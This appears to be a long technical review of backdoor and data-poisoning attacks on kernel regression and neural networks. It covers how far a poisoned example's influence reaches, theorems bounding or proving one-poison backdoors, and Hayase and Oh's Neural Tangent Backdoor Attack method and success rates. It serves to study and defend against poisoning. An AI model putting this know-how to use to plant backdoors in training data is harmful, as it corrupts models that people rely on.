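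The table gives weights halfway between training points, in the middle of a long row. The Laplace bandwidth σ equals one spacing.

| Distance in spacings | Laplace kernel value | Laplace weight | Cubic spline weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 2.5 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3.5 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |

At a distance of 10.5 spacings, the spline weight is about a millionth. Jarre found similar exponential decay when points were placed randomly instead of evenly. *Interpolating splines on graphs for data science applications* (2018) proves exponential decay for a kind of spline on networks of linked data points, so the pattern is not limited to points on a line.

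### Splines and shallow networks

Cubic splines matter here because some wide ReLU networks produce them. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, Jin and Montúfar (2020) studied networks with one input, one hidden layer of n neurons, and biases. They proved that if a suitable straight line is first subtracted from the labels, the trained network comes within about 1/√n of a particular curve. Of all the curves that fit the labels, it is the one whose difference from the network's starting function has the least total squared curvature, weighted by location.

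The weighting depends on how the network's parameters are initialised. With suitable uniform distributions, it is constant over the data, and the change in the network's function during training is an ordinary cubic spline. With Gaussian weights and biases, the penalty on curvature grows with distance from the origin, so the curve bends more easily near it.

In several dimensions, with a constant weighting, Jin and Montúfar's solution is a sum of terms λⱼ‖x − xⱼ‖³ plus a linear function. Each term grows with the cube of the distance, much faster than the NTK does. The sum grows more slowly than its terms because the coefficients λⱼ must add up to zero, and so must the products λⱼxⱼ. In one dimension this is again the cubic spline, whose weights shrink to 0.27 times their size with each successive point. A kernel can therefore grow without limit while the influence of each training point decays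 exponentially.

The multiquadric kernel, √(x² + c²), also grows with distance, yet on an evenly spaced grid the effect of one data value falls like 1/|x|⁵, according to *Cardinal Interpolation With General Multiquadrics* (2015). With a Gaussian kernel, the effect falls exponentially, more slowly than the kernel itself.

These results do not carry over directly to the NTK of the previous section, because in Jin and Montúfar's setting nearly all the learning happens in the outgoing weights. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019) also obtains cubic splines under one scaling of the network, but notes that the scaling behind the NTK gives a different kernel. That kernel includes the incoming weights' κ₀ term, which has a sharp peak at zero distance, like the Laplace kernel. When the data are dense, its one-dimensional fits should therefore screen off distant points at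 least as quickly as cubic splines do.

Screening also stops at the edge of the data. A cubic spline with no curvature at its ends continues as a straight line beyond the last training point. In a long row of evenly spaced points, the last point's weight t spacings beyond the end is 1 + 1.27t, or 13.7 at ten spacings. With the Laplace kernel, the weight there falls exponentially. An attacker who can relabel a point at the edge can therefore affect predictions much farther away outside the data than inside it.

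### When nearby data screen off distant data

Geostatisticians call it the screening effect when nearby observations reduce the influence of more distant ones. Stein (2011), in *When does the screening effect hold?*, notes that the effect is exact only in very special cases, such as the Laplace kernel on a line. He therefore asks whether distant observations still improve a prediction as the nearby ones move ever closer to the test point.

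The number of nearby observations needed to remove a distant one's influence depends on the kernel's smoothness. For (1 + |x|)e^(−|x|), which is smoother than the Laplace kernel, one is not enough. An observation at distance 1 still reduces the mean squared error by about 30%, because it helps to estimate the slope. A second nearby observation provides the slope, so the distant one adds nothing in the limit. Stein conjectures that on a line, a random function with p derivatives requires more than p nearby observations, if the kernel's high-frequency content changes slowly.

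Without that condition, screening can fail even when the kernel decays quickly. The triangular kernel falls in a straight line to zero at distance 1, where it has a second kink. Two observations at about that distance reduce the error by a quarter, however close the nearest observation is. In two dimensions, distant points still have an effect of about 14% under the Laplace kernel that measures distance along the axes, e^(−|s|−|t|), where s and t are the horizontal and vertical distances.

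Screening can also occur with a long-range kernel. *D-STEM v2* (2021), which describes software for mapping measurements over space and time, relies on screening even when correlations extend over long distances. *Space-Time Covariance with Screening Effects, Markov Property, and Long-Range Dependence* (2026) attributes the effect mainly to how the covariance behaves near zero distance, where the ReLU NTK and the Laplace kernel have the same kind of sharp peak. One would therefore expect both kernels to screen off a distant poison when clean data lie densely around a test input, even though their long-range values differ. This is only an expectation, because most of the theory assumes that the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, which is not true of the NTK.

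In high-dimensional data, a test point may have no close neighbours to screen out distant training points. If all the distances are equal, a Laplace kernel gives each of the n training examples the same weight, κ/(1 − κ + nκ), where κ is the shared kernel value. Each example's influence is then diluted as it is in very deep ReLU networks, so locality alone gives the Laplace kernel no advantage here.

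In the trained network, Hayase and Oh's attack worked less well on examples seen in training than on new ones. This fits the idea that training data constrain nearby predictions. Hayase and Oh suggested that predictions near training points are harder to influence, but left the question open.

### Ridge, early stopping and data density

With a ridge, a clean neighbour no longer fixes the prediction at its own location, so some of a distant point's effect can pass through it. Ding and Zhang's formula for noisy measurements shows how this happens, since independent noise of variance λ enters the equations exactly as a ridge does. The noise adds a correction to the sparse inverse matrix, and the correction generally links every pair of points.

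A ridge lowers a training point's weight at its own location but extends its influence to more distant points. For the Laplace kernel with σ equal to the spacing between points, a ridge of λ = 1 reduces the weight at the point itself from 1 to 0.47 and raises the weight two points away from 0 to 0.017. Beyond that, the weight is multiplied by 0.19 with each further point. At λ = 10 this factor is 0.33, so the influence spreads farther, but the weight at the point itself is only 0.09. The factor can never exceed 0.37, which is how much the kernel itself is multiplied by over one spacing.

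It also weakens the faint-trigger attack. If the clean data firmly determine every other direction, the weight in the linear example becomes ε/(ε² + λ). With ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, it falls from 10 to about 0.1. The best trigger strength is now √λ, so a faint trigger is no longer the most effective.

Stopping training early has much the same effect as adding a ridge penalty. Gradient descent fits each pattern in the labels at a rate given by an eigenvalue μ of the kernel matrix, so by time t it has fitted a share 1 − e^(−μt) of that pattern. Ridge regression with penalty λ fits a share μ/(μ + λ), which is similar when λ = 1/t. Jin and Montúfar show that after t steps their network approximates a smoothing spline, which balances closeness to the labels against a curvature penalty proportional to 1/t. *How Implicit Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* (2019)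 finds a similar result for networks with a fixed random first layer.

In the limit of very short training or a very large ridge, the inverse matrix drops out. The prediction becomes a small constant times the sum of k(x, xᵢ)yᵢ, so a label's influence is proportional to its kernel value. This is the regime in which plots of the kernel show influence directly. Hayase and Oh instead trained their image network until its loss was below 10⁻⁷, which is much closer to an exact fit.

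More clean data shorten a point's reach. In the exact fits above, the reach is a fixed number of spacings, so halving the spacing halves the distance. With a ridge and closely spaced points, the influence under a Laplace kernel falls exponentially over a length L given by

1/L² = 1/σ² + 2/(λσh)

where h is the spacing. With σ = λ = 1, a spacing of 0.01 gives L ≈ 0.07. Making the data four times as dense roughly halves both the reach and the peak. A poisoned example in a gap between clean examples meets less resistance, so the average density of a dataset can be a poor guide to its protection.

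### Fitting a wrong label with a spike

A model can reproduce a wrong label exactly and still predict well almost everywhere else. Its accuracy elsewhere depends on how wide a region each wrong label disturbs.

With standard kernels, a wrong label disturbs predictions over too wide a region to ignore. *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (Rakhlin and Zhai, 2018) studies exact fits to labels with random errors. For moderate and wide bandwidths, each wrong label causes a substantial error in a region about as wide as the distance to the nearest training point. With n examples, such a region has a volume of order 1/n, so n noisy labels cause a total error that does not vanish as the dataset grows. For narrow bandwidths, the prediction falls towards zero between the training points. In any fixed odd dimension, no bandwidth avoids both problems.

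*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to models that only partly fit the noise, and to ReLU NTKs on part of a sphere. Both proofs add up the local damage to show that the total is large, but they do not show that the damage stays local.

Haas and colleagues then built a kernel that does confine it, by adding a narrow spike to an ordinary smooth kernel:

k(x, x′) = k_smooth(x, x′) + ρ · k_spike(x, x′)

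The spike is so narrow that it is practically zero between any two different training points, so it adds ρ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere, just as a ridge of ρ would. At a test input away from the training points, the spike contributes nothing, and the model predicts the same value as ridge regression with the smooth kernel. At each training point, the spike adds the difference between that smooth prediction and the label. If ρ shrinks slowly enough and the spikes narrow fast enough as data accumulate, the predictions converge to the true function even though the model fits every noisy label.

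The same trick works in a neural network. Haas and colleagues replaced the ReLU activation with ReLU(z) + 0.014 sin(100z + π/4), which adds a tiny, rapid ripple. They trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points from a circle. Both the ordinary ReLU network and the rippled one fitted the noise. The ordinary network predicted poorly between the points, but the rippled network's test error was close to the best possible. When they put the rippled network's trained weights into an ordinary ReLU network, the spikes disappeared, leaving a smooth curve.

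A poisoned example that the model has memorised may therefore have little influence elsewhere, so perfect accuracy on the poisoned examples is weak evidence of a successful attack. But the result concerns random errors, which tend to cancel in the smooth part of the fit, whereas an attacker can choose wrong labels that all shift predictions in the same direction. In the linear trigger example with a ridge of 1, one poisoned image with a full-strength trigger has a weight of ½ on triggered inputs, and a hundred such images have a combined weight of 100/101. Spikes of height ρ = 1 would not change these weights, because the model still behaves like ridge regression away from the training points.

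## Theorems on the largest effect of one or a few training points

The update formula for one added point depends on all the clean inputs, so its result changes with the dataset. Some theorems instead cover whole classes of datasets. Two of them limit the effect a training point can have, and another shows that a single point is enough for a backdoor. All of these results depend heavily on the length of the added input.

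### Bounded influence

Robust statistics studies how far a few bad observations can move an estimate. One of its main tools is the influence function, introduced by the statistician Frank Hampel. When we replace a share ε of the data with copies of one point z = (x, y) and refit the model, the fitted function changes. The influence function at z is the limit of this change divided by ε as ε goes to zero. If it is bounded, its size stays below some fixed limit for every z.

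Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, worked out the influence function for a general form of kernel regression, which minimises

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖²

Here L is a loss function, and ‖f‖ is the norm of f in the kernel's function space. With the squared loss, this is kernel ridge regression with ridge parameter nλ.

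The part of the influence function that depends on z is a product. One factor is the slope of the loss at the new point, which measures how hard that point pulls on the fit. The other is the kernel function k(·, x), transformed by an operator that depends only on the original data. Before the transformation, its norm is √k(x, x). Bounding the product therefore takes two conditions:

- **The loss is Lipschitz**, meaning that its slope never exceeds a fixed number. The squared loss fails because its slope grows with the error. If the model predicts 0, a label of 100 pulls a hundred times as hard as a label of 1. The logistic and Huber losses pass, because they grow only linearly for large errors.
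- **The kernel is bounded**, meaning that k(x, x) never exceeds a fixed number. For the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, k(x, x) is always 1. For the linear kernel it is ‖x‖², which has no upper limit.

When both conditions hold, Christmann and Steinwart also bound the effect of adding one whole point to a finite dataset. If k(x, x) is at most b and the slope of the loss is at most ℓ, their result implies that the prediction at any input changes by at most 2bℓ/(nλ). With b = ℓ = 1, n = 1,000 and λ = 0.05, this bound is 0.04, whatever input and label the attacker picks. The bound goes to infinity as λ goes to zero, so it gives no guarantee for a model that fits its training labels exactly.

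The two-layer ReLU NTK has k(x, x) = 2‖x‖², so it fails the second condition when inputs can be arbitrarily long. If all inputs are images with pixel values in a fixed range, their lengths are limited and the kernel is bounded, but b grows with the square of the maximum allowed length. The strength of the guarantee then depends on whether anyone enforces that limit on incoming data.

The condition on the loss matters less for classification, because an attacker can't submit an extreme label when every label must be +1 or −1. With a bounded kernel and a positive λ, the predictions are bounded too, so even the squared loss has a bounded slope over the values that can occur.

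One whole training point can have a limited effect even when the influence function is unbounded. In the earlier example of contradictory labels on a single ray, the clean data at length 1 give the fitted line a slope of −1. If a point at length s with the label +1 receives a share ε of the weight, the slope starts to rise at a rate of s(s + 1) per unit of ε, which is 110 for s = 10. If that rate held until the poison made up half the data, the slope would rise by 55. It rises by only 1.09, to the 0.09 found earlier, because the poison's error shrinks as the model begins to fit it. With one poison point and one clean point, the slope can reach at most 0.21, when the poison is at a length of about 2.4.

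Christmann and Steinwart illustrated both conditions with 101 points scattered around a straight line, with x between −5 and 5. Changing one label to 100 moved a Gaussian-kernel fit much more under the squared loss than under a Lipschitz loss. With the Lipschitz loss, they then added up to three points at x = 100 with the label 0. This changed the linear-kernel fit a great deal but left the Gaussian-kernel fit stable, so a Lipschitz loss is not enough if the kernel is unbounded. They also warned that no kernel makes predictions reliable where there are almost no training data, since a single new point there can have a large effect if the function space is rich enough.

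*Statistical Robustness of Kernel Learning Estimator with Respect to Data Perturbation* (Zhang, Xu and Sun, 2024) extends the influence-function analysis to problems that also constrain the fitted function.

### What one layer normalisation changes

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the values in one layer of a network and divides them by their standard deviation. Doubling all the values doesn't change the result, so most of the information about an input's length disappears at that layer.

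*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves two theorems about infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence on the squared loss. Both are about the network's prediction averaged over random initialisations.

Without layer normalisation, some finite training set makes the predictions unbounded. For a bias-free ReLU network, this follows directly from homogeneity. The theorem also covers networks with biases and some other activations, such as leaky ReLU.

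With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, k(x, x) is at most some constant M for every input x, however large its norm. The predictions are then bounded for every training set whose kernel matrix is invertible. Ziomek and colleagues extended this result to activations such as GELU, which behave like ReLU only for large inputs.

The bound on the predictions follows in three steps. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K, and let Y be the largest absolute value among the n labels.

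1. The prediction k(x, X)K⁻¹y is the inner product of the vectors K^(−1/2)k(X, x) and K^(−1/2)y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its absolute value is at most the product of their lengths.
2. The squared length of K^(−1/2)k(X, x) is k(x, X)K⁻¹k(X, x). Subtracting this from k(x, x) leaves r(x, x), the part of the kernel value that the training inputs can't reproduce. Since r(x, x) is never negative, the squared length is at most M.
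3. The squared length of K^(−1/2)y is at most ‖y‖²/μ, which is at most nY²/μ.

Together these give

|f(x)| ≤ Y √(nM/μ)

The published bound is n√(MY/μ), where Y is the largest label. This can't be right in general, because doubling every label doubles the prediction but raises the bound by only 41%. For example, with M = μ = 1 and a single training point labeled 100, the model predicts 100 at that point, but the bound is 10. The conclusion that a finite bound exists still stands.

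A finite bound can still be very large. It grows as μ shrinks, and an attacker can shrink μ by adding a near copy of a clean example. Suppose the training set has only two points, with labels +1 and −1. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.9998 with the other. Then μ = 0.0002 and the bound is 100.

How close predictions come to this bound depends on the kernel's smoothness. With a Gaussian kernel, the two points are 0.02 bandwidths apart, and the prediction reaches about 61 in absolute value roughly one bandwidth away. With a Laplace kernel and the same kernel matrix, no prediction exceeds 1 in absolute value, because the kernel's sharp peak lets the model fit both labels without making large predictions elsewhere.

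Ziomek and colleagues' theorem limits how extreme outputs can be, but even a tight bound would not prevent poisoning. A backdoor only has to move a prediction from about −1 to just above 0, and both values are within the range of the training labels.

Nor does layer normalisation make the kernel local. When it comes straight after the first linear layer, Ziomek and colleagues show that the NTK depends on the two inputs only through their soft cosine,

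(x·x′/d + β²) / √[(‖x‖²/d + β²)(‖x′‖²/d + β²)]

where d is the number of input coordinates and β is the scale of the biases. For long inputs, this is almost the ordinary cosine of the angle between them. With β = 1, two inputs on the same ray with lengths 10√d and 1,000√d have a soft cosine of 0.995, so the kernel barely distinguishes them. A distant training point can still have a strong influence, but making it even longer adds almost nothing.

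Ziomek and colleagues also trained finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. On one-dimensional toy data, the outputs of plain ReLU networks kept growing outside the training range, but the outputs levelled off in networks with at least one layer normalisation. They then trained networks to predict a structural property of small proteins and tested them on larger ones. The networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation, and those without it explained 31%. On proteins within the training size range, all the networks explained about 60%. These experiments support the claim about extrapolation, but none of them used poisoned training data.

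The guarantee also depends on how training finds the weights. Ziomek and colleagues show that a network with layer normalisation can have weights that fit the training data as well as possible and still produce unbounded outputs. Gradient descent from a random start avoids such weights in the infinite-width limit.

### One long poisoned point

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to create a backdoor. Earlier theorems about single poisons assumed that the attacker knew the whole training set or its exact distribution. Theorems about less informed attackers generally required many more poisons.

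The simplest case is a linear classifier f(x) = w·x. Training minimises ½λ‖w‖² plus the sum of the hinge losses, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), over the training examples. An example's hinge loss is zero when f(x) has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1.

Let the n clean inputs have length at most R. The poisoned input p has length s and the attacker's label, +1. Its direction is nearly perpendicular to the clean data, so that the cosine of its angle with any clean input is at most τ in absolute value. The theorem guarantees f(p) ≥ 1 after training if

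s² > nτRs + λ

The three terms in the inequality represent competing pushes on f(p), the output at p. While f(p) is below 1, the poison's loss pushes it up with strength s². Each clean example can push it down with strength at most τRs, and the penalty on w adds less than λ. If the inequality holds, the upward push is stronger than all the others combined, so training cannot settle on a classifier with f(p) below 1.

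When the clean data dominate the right-hand side, the required length is about nτR. It grows with the number of clean examples because the proof allows for all of them counteracting the poison at once. A high input dimension d helps the attacker because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to the other data, and τ shrinks roughly like √(log n / d). For 1,000 images of 784 pixels, a random direction gives τ ≈ 0.16 with 99% probability, so the theorem requires a poison about 160 times as long as the longest clean image.

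In some datasets, every clean input is zero along some direction, such as a pixel that is always black. In that direction τ = 0, and the condition becomes s > √λ, however many clean examples there are. The poisoned linear model then makes exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as a clean model. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding an input coordinate that was zero for every clean example. On 100 test inputs, the two models' predictions were identical to two decimal places.

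The trigger in the theorem adds a multiple of p to the test input. If clean outputs always lie between −B and B, adding B·p raises the output by at least B, enough to give any test input the attacker's class. A large enough multiple of p has the same effect in a bias-free ReLU network. Because the network is homogeneous, its output at x + αp equals α times its output at p + x/α. As α grows, p + x/α approaches p, where the network has learned the attacker's label.

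To prove that a network learns this label, Peinemann and colleagues compare the same competing pulls using the NTK as it evolves during training. They assume very wide layers and weights that stay near their random starting values, and say their results are particularly relevant to this regime. The required length again grows with n, but a high input dimension helps the attacker less than in the linear case. A wide random ReLU layer maps two perpendicular inputs to vectors with a cosine of about 0.32, so clean examples interfere with the poison in later layers even if they are perpendicular to it at the input.

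The attacker does not need to see any training example, but must know quite a lot about the training process:

- the number of training examples and the greatest length of a clean input
- the model's architecture, the learning algorithm and the strength of any penalty on the weights
- the range of the model's outputs
- for a ReLU network, a bound on how fast the output changes near the poison
- for linear regression, the trained model's answers to queries

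Peinemann and colleagues tested one-poison attacks on seven datasets, including spam detection, phishing detection and CIFAR-10. On the five classification tasks, the poisoned models gave every test input with the trigger the attacker's label. Accuracy on clean inputs fell modestly in some cases. The poisons could be much shorter than the theorem requires. One reason is that the theorem assumes the worst case, whereas clean examples with opposite labels partly cancel each other's effect on the model. On the spam data, CIFAR-10 and a set of voice recordings from Parkinson's patients, the poisons were no longer than the longest clean input, although the CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times that length.

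The study does not consider detection. Even the simplest check on input length would catch a poison 160 times as long as any clean image. A poison of ordinary length would pass, but an image made from a random direction looks like noise, so a person or an outlier filter might notice it.

The theorem is also weak evidence for Hayase and Oh's conjecture, because a single long poison works against local methods too. If the attacker adds the poison p to a test input x, then x + p is at most R away from the poison and at least s − 2R away from every clean example. If s is greater than 3R, the poison is the nearest training example, so even a nearest-neighbour classifier gives x + p the attacker's label. A Laplace kernel does the same once s is large enough. An experiment needs poisons and triggers of ordinary length to distinguish neural kernels from local ones.

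The proof for ReLU networks fails when the network uses layer normalisation. The outputs then no longer grow in proportion to the input, and the poison's effect on its own output, k(p, p), can never exceed M. Whether one poison could still succeed in some other way remains open.

### Many copies of one poison

An attacker who cannot use a very long input might instead insert the same poison several times. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, derived a simple law for this case. Suppose the training set contains m identical copies of an input p with the label y. Kernel regression with a ridge of c then changes its prediction at a triggered input x by about

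k(x, p) · y · m / (c + k(p, p) · m)

The effect grows in proportion to the number of copies, m, while m is small. It reaches half its maximum when m = c/k(p, p), then levels off at y·k(x, p)/k(p, p).

For example, take c = 10, k(p, p) = 1, k(x, p) = 0.8 and y = +1.

| Copies m | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 |

If the clean model predicts −0.5 at x, 17 copies are enough to change the predicted class. If it predicts −0.9, no number of copies is enough, because the change cannot exceed 0.8.

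Granziol's law assumes that the clean data barely interact with the poison. The one-point update formula removes this assumption, since m copies with a ridge of c have the same effect as one copy with a ridge of c/m. The exact change is

r(x, p) · m / (c + r(p, p) · m) × (y − f(p))

where f is the clean model and r, as before, is the part of the kernel that the clean examples leave unexplained, now computed with the ridge included. The curve has the same shape, but clean data near the poison stretch it out. If they leave only a tenth of k(p, p) in the example above, the attacker needs 100 copies instead of 10 to reach half the maximum. With no ridge, one copy already has the full effect and further copies add nothing.

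Under this law, whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisons or a certain fraction of the dataset depends on how c changes with the training set size n. Granziol sets c = nλ because the penalty is weighed against the average error. If λ stays the same as the dataset grows, only the fraction m/n matters. With λ = 0.01 and k(p, p) = 1, the effect reaches half its maximum when poisons make up 1% of the data, which is 10 examples in 1,000 or 1,000 in 100,000. If c stays at 10 instead, ten copies reach half the maximum in both datasets, as long as the extra clean data do not lie too close to the poison.

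With the two-layer ReLU NTK, a longer poison p again needs fewer copies to approach its maximum effect, but that maximum is smaller. Making p ten times as long divides the number of copies needed to reach half the maximum by 100 and the maximum itself by 10.

Granziol also asks whether a defender could detect such a cluster by measuring how sharply the model's output changes around a triggered input. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ, if the poison dominates the output at distance δ from it, the squared gradient there is δ²/σ⁴ times the square of the poison's effect. This is nearly zero close to the poison, so a strong attack can leave almost no trace in the gradient. The result depends on the Gaussian kernel being flat at its peak. For a Laplace kernel, the corresponding factor is 1/σ² at any distance, which is 100 times as large when δ = 0.1σ.

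Backdoor poisons are rarely exact copies, because the attacker usually puts the same trigger on many different images. Granziol argues that a trained network can nevertheless represent them almost identically. In a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, images with the trigger were close together in the features just before the final layer. For each of the nine non-target classes, adding the trigger cut the distance between the class's average features and those of the target class to 20–30% of its former value. The triggered images still varied, but Granziol did not measure how far this variation shifts the results from the law for identical copies.

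## Backdoor experiments comparing a neural kernel with a local kernel

A single very long poison works against both neural and local kernels, so it can't show whether neural kernels are easier to backdoor. Hayase and Oh compared the two directly, first on an artificial dataset and then on photographs. They also designed poisons with a neural kernel and used them against real networks.

### A backdoor in three dimensions

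Inputs in the artificial dataset have three coordinates, (x, y, z). The 402 clean points form two rows, one at y = 1 and one at y = −1, and each point's label equals its y coordinate. In each row, x runs from −100 to 100 in steps of 1, which gives each class some variety. The z coordinate is 0 for every clean point.

The trigger adds 1 to a point's z-coordinate. The attacker wants the model to classify every triggered point from the negative row as positive, and may add one poison point at (0, −1, ε) with the label +1. Hayase and Oh chose the height ε separately for each kernel. For the Laplace kernel, the best height was 1, which is where the trigger moves the middle point of the row. For the NTK, the attack grew stronger as ε shrank towards zero, and they used one millionth.

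The trigger flipped the predicted class of every test point with the NTK, but of only one with the Laplace kernel. The poison's effect on the Laplace kernel model was negligible beyond |x| = 10. The two models had similar class boundaries on inputs without the trigger.

Hayase and Oh explain the NTK result by saying that the poison's influence "remains high even from a great distance". This is weaker than their conjecture that influence grows with distance. The same dataset can be used to check which of the two the attack depends on.

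### Reach without growth

With a linear kernel, this dataset is another case of the faint-trigger example. The poison changes every triggered prediction by 2/ε, whatever the input's x coordinate, so the change is two million when ε is one millionth.

The kernel value between the poison and a triggered input from the negative row is 1 + ε at every x, so this kernel gives distant points no extra weight. One poison still creates a perfect backdoor, because whatever the model learns about z at x = 0 carries over unchanged to every other x. Distance from the data can't explain this effect, since the poison lies almost on top of a clean point.

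The linear kernel is the extreme case. The ReLU NTK has a kink at zero distance, so the denominator in the formula for adding one point shrinks only like ε, not ε², and the change tends to a finite value as the poison approaches the clean plane.

For the two-layer ReLU NTK, that value is π. This kernel is exactly the linear kernel x·x′ plus a second kernel that stays the same when one input changes sign. As ε shrinks, the denominator approaches 2ε/π, so the linear part changes the triggered prediction at every x by 2 · ε / (2ε/π) = π. The second kernel adds to this change near the poison, and its contribution fades with distance.

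The table compares four kernels for a poison very close to the clean plane. Clean predictions for these triggered inputs are near −1, so the poison must raise them by about 1 to flip the class. With c = 0.225, the homogeneous Laplace kernel is as sharp at zero distance as the NTK.

| Kernel | Kernel value with poison, x = 10 | Kernel value, x = 100 | Change in prediction, x = 10 | Change, x = 100 |
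|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 2/ε | 2/ε |
| Two-layer ReLU NTK | 4.3 | 33 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Homogeneous Laplace, c = 0.225 | 8.2 | 80 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Laplace, σ = 6.33 | 0.20 | about 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 | almost 0 |

Between x = 10 and x = 100, the NTK's value grows almost eightfold while the poison's influence falls slightly. The homogeneous Laplace kernel grows even faster, but its backdoor fails at both distances, and no choice of c would raise the change at x = 100 above about 0.7. Growth with length is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this attack. The backdoor works with the NTK because a large part of that kernel is linear, so fitting data in one region changes predictions everywhere else.

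These figures are for a two-layer network, and deeper kernels will give different ones, but they support a modified version of the conjecture, in which a poison's influence under the NTK levels off instead of fading to zero. Hayase and Oh report only one Laplace bandwidth, but the figures suggest this isn't a problem for the comparison. For a poison this close to the plane, the change at distance d is about e^(−d/σ)/d, so it can't exceed 1/d at any bandwidth σ.

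The dataset is nevertheless about as favourable to the attacker as possible. The clean inputs range in length from 1 to about 100, so they extend far from the unit sphere, where the two kernels are most alike. The trigger points in a direction that no clean point uses, so the clean data do not constrain the model's slope in that direction. According to Peinemann and colleagues, *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) showed that when clean data follow a normal distribution, the most successful triggers point in the direction in which the data vary least. The trigger here is the limiting case, because the clean data do not vary in its direction at all.

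### The same comparison on photographs

Hayase and Oh next attacked both kernels on the deer and truck images of CIFAR-10, with faint stripes as the trigger. They started from random images and adjusted the pixels to make the backdoor as strong as possible. One poisoned image achieved an attack success rate of 100% against the NTK, while ten achieved 11% against the Laplace kernel. Clean accuracy was 93% for both. The success rates are for triggered images that were available when the poisons were designed, and Hayase and Oh give no figures for new images in this comparison.

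They concluded that the Laplace kernel cannot learn the poison without losing accuracy on clean data. This can't be literally true, because their regression has no ridge, and without one, a Laplace kernel fits the label of every distinct training example. The Laplace model must have learned all ten poisons, but it failed to apply their label to other images with the trigger.

Part of the reason may be that a faint trigger barely changes the pixel distance between images, which is all the Laplace kernel depends on. Suppose two photographs are 70 units apart and the trigger has length 5. They are still 70 apart if both carry the trigger, and 70.2 apart if only one does and the trigger is perpendicular to the difference between them. A triggered truck and a clean truck are therefore almost equally close to the poison. This would protect the kernel against faint triggers even if its value fell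 slowly with distance.

The result also depends on the search. One optimiser, starting from random noise, did not find ten effective images, but this does not prove that none exist. A random image and a standardised CIFAR-10 photograph, each with 3,072 pixel values, are typically about 78 units apart. If Hayase and Oh used the bandwidth of 6.33 here too, that distance gives a kernel value of roughly four millionths. Small changes to the pixels would then make almost no difference to any prediction, leaving the search very little to guide it. However, the same kind of start was good enough for the NTK, so the neural kernel was at least much easier to attack.

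The comparison may also be unfair because the attack normally uses the empirical NTK of a trained convolutional network. If this experiment did too, the neural kernel used features learned from images of deer and trucks, while the local kernel had only raw pixels. Geifman and colleagues' patch-based version of the homogeneous Laplace kernel would have made the comparison fairer.

### From the kernel to a trained network

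A backdoor in a kernel model is of practical interest only if it also works on the network that the kernel stands in for. Hayase and Oh call their method the Neural Tangent Backdoor Attack, or NTBA. It has three steps:

1. Train the network on clean data and compute its empirical NTK at the final weights. Kernel regression with this NTK then serves as a fast substitute for retraining the network.
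2. Put the trigger on every available training image and pick a starting set one image at a time, each time taking the image that most improves the attack on the kernel model.
3. Adjust the pixels of those images to improve the attack further.

They then trained a fresh WideResNet, a common convolutional network, on about 8,000 clean images plus the finished poisons. The baseline attack picks truck images at random, adds the full trigger and labels them "deer". All success rates below are measured on new images.

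| Poisons | NTBA, kernel model | NTBA, trained network | Random poisons, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 5.5% |
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |
| 100 | | | 79.1% |
| 300 | | | 89.3% |
| 1,000 | | | 95.0% |

Thirty designed poisons worked about as well as 300 random ones. This is strong evidence that a few examples can make a network vulnerable even when images vary across tens of thousands of pixels, and that the number of poisons is a poor measure of the danger.

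The kernel model, however, overestimated how much a single poisoned example could affect the network. The poison that fooled the kernel on 85.2% of triggered images fooled the network on only 11.0%, compared with the 5.5% that the network misclassified without any poison.

A second trigger, a small checkered patch at a random position, gave similar but weaker results. Ten designed poisons reached 36.0%, compared with 9.8% for random ones, and thirty reached 65.5%, compared with 20.6%. On some images the optimiser left the patch almost unchanged instead of fading it. Hayase and Oh suspect it got stuck.

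The attacker needs to know a lot, including the network's architecture and much of its training data. When Hayase and Oh gave the attacker only a quarter of the data, ten poisons still succeeded on 73.4% of triggered images, compared with 96.3% for an attacker who had all of it. Their main results give 72.1%, not 96.3%, for the same number of poisons, and they do not explain the difference, so the drop between the two attackers is more informative than either success rate alone.

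### Which kernel designs a working attack

Hayase and Oh also removed or replaced parts of the method, using ten poisons each time.

| Version of the attack | Success on the network |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.1% |
| Infinite-width NTK instead of the trained network's NTK | 23.1% |
| Chosen starting images, no further optimisation | 16.2% |
| Random noise as starting images | 12.0% |
| NTK of the network at its random starting weights | 11.3% |

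The second row is the strongest evidence against the conjecture. Hayase and Oh based their explanation on the infinite-width NTK, whose curves rise with distance. But poisons designed with an infinite-width NTK reached only 23.1%, compared with 21.3% for random images. Those poisons worked well on the kernel they were designed for, so they fell short because the kernel was a poor model of the network, not because the optimisation had failed.

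Computing the empirical NTK after a single pass through the data, instead of at the random starting weights, improved the attack dramatically. The attack kept improving with further training until the network converged. The useful kernel therefore reflected features the network had learned, and nobody has shown that this kernel's influence grows, or even levels off, with distance between images.

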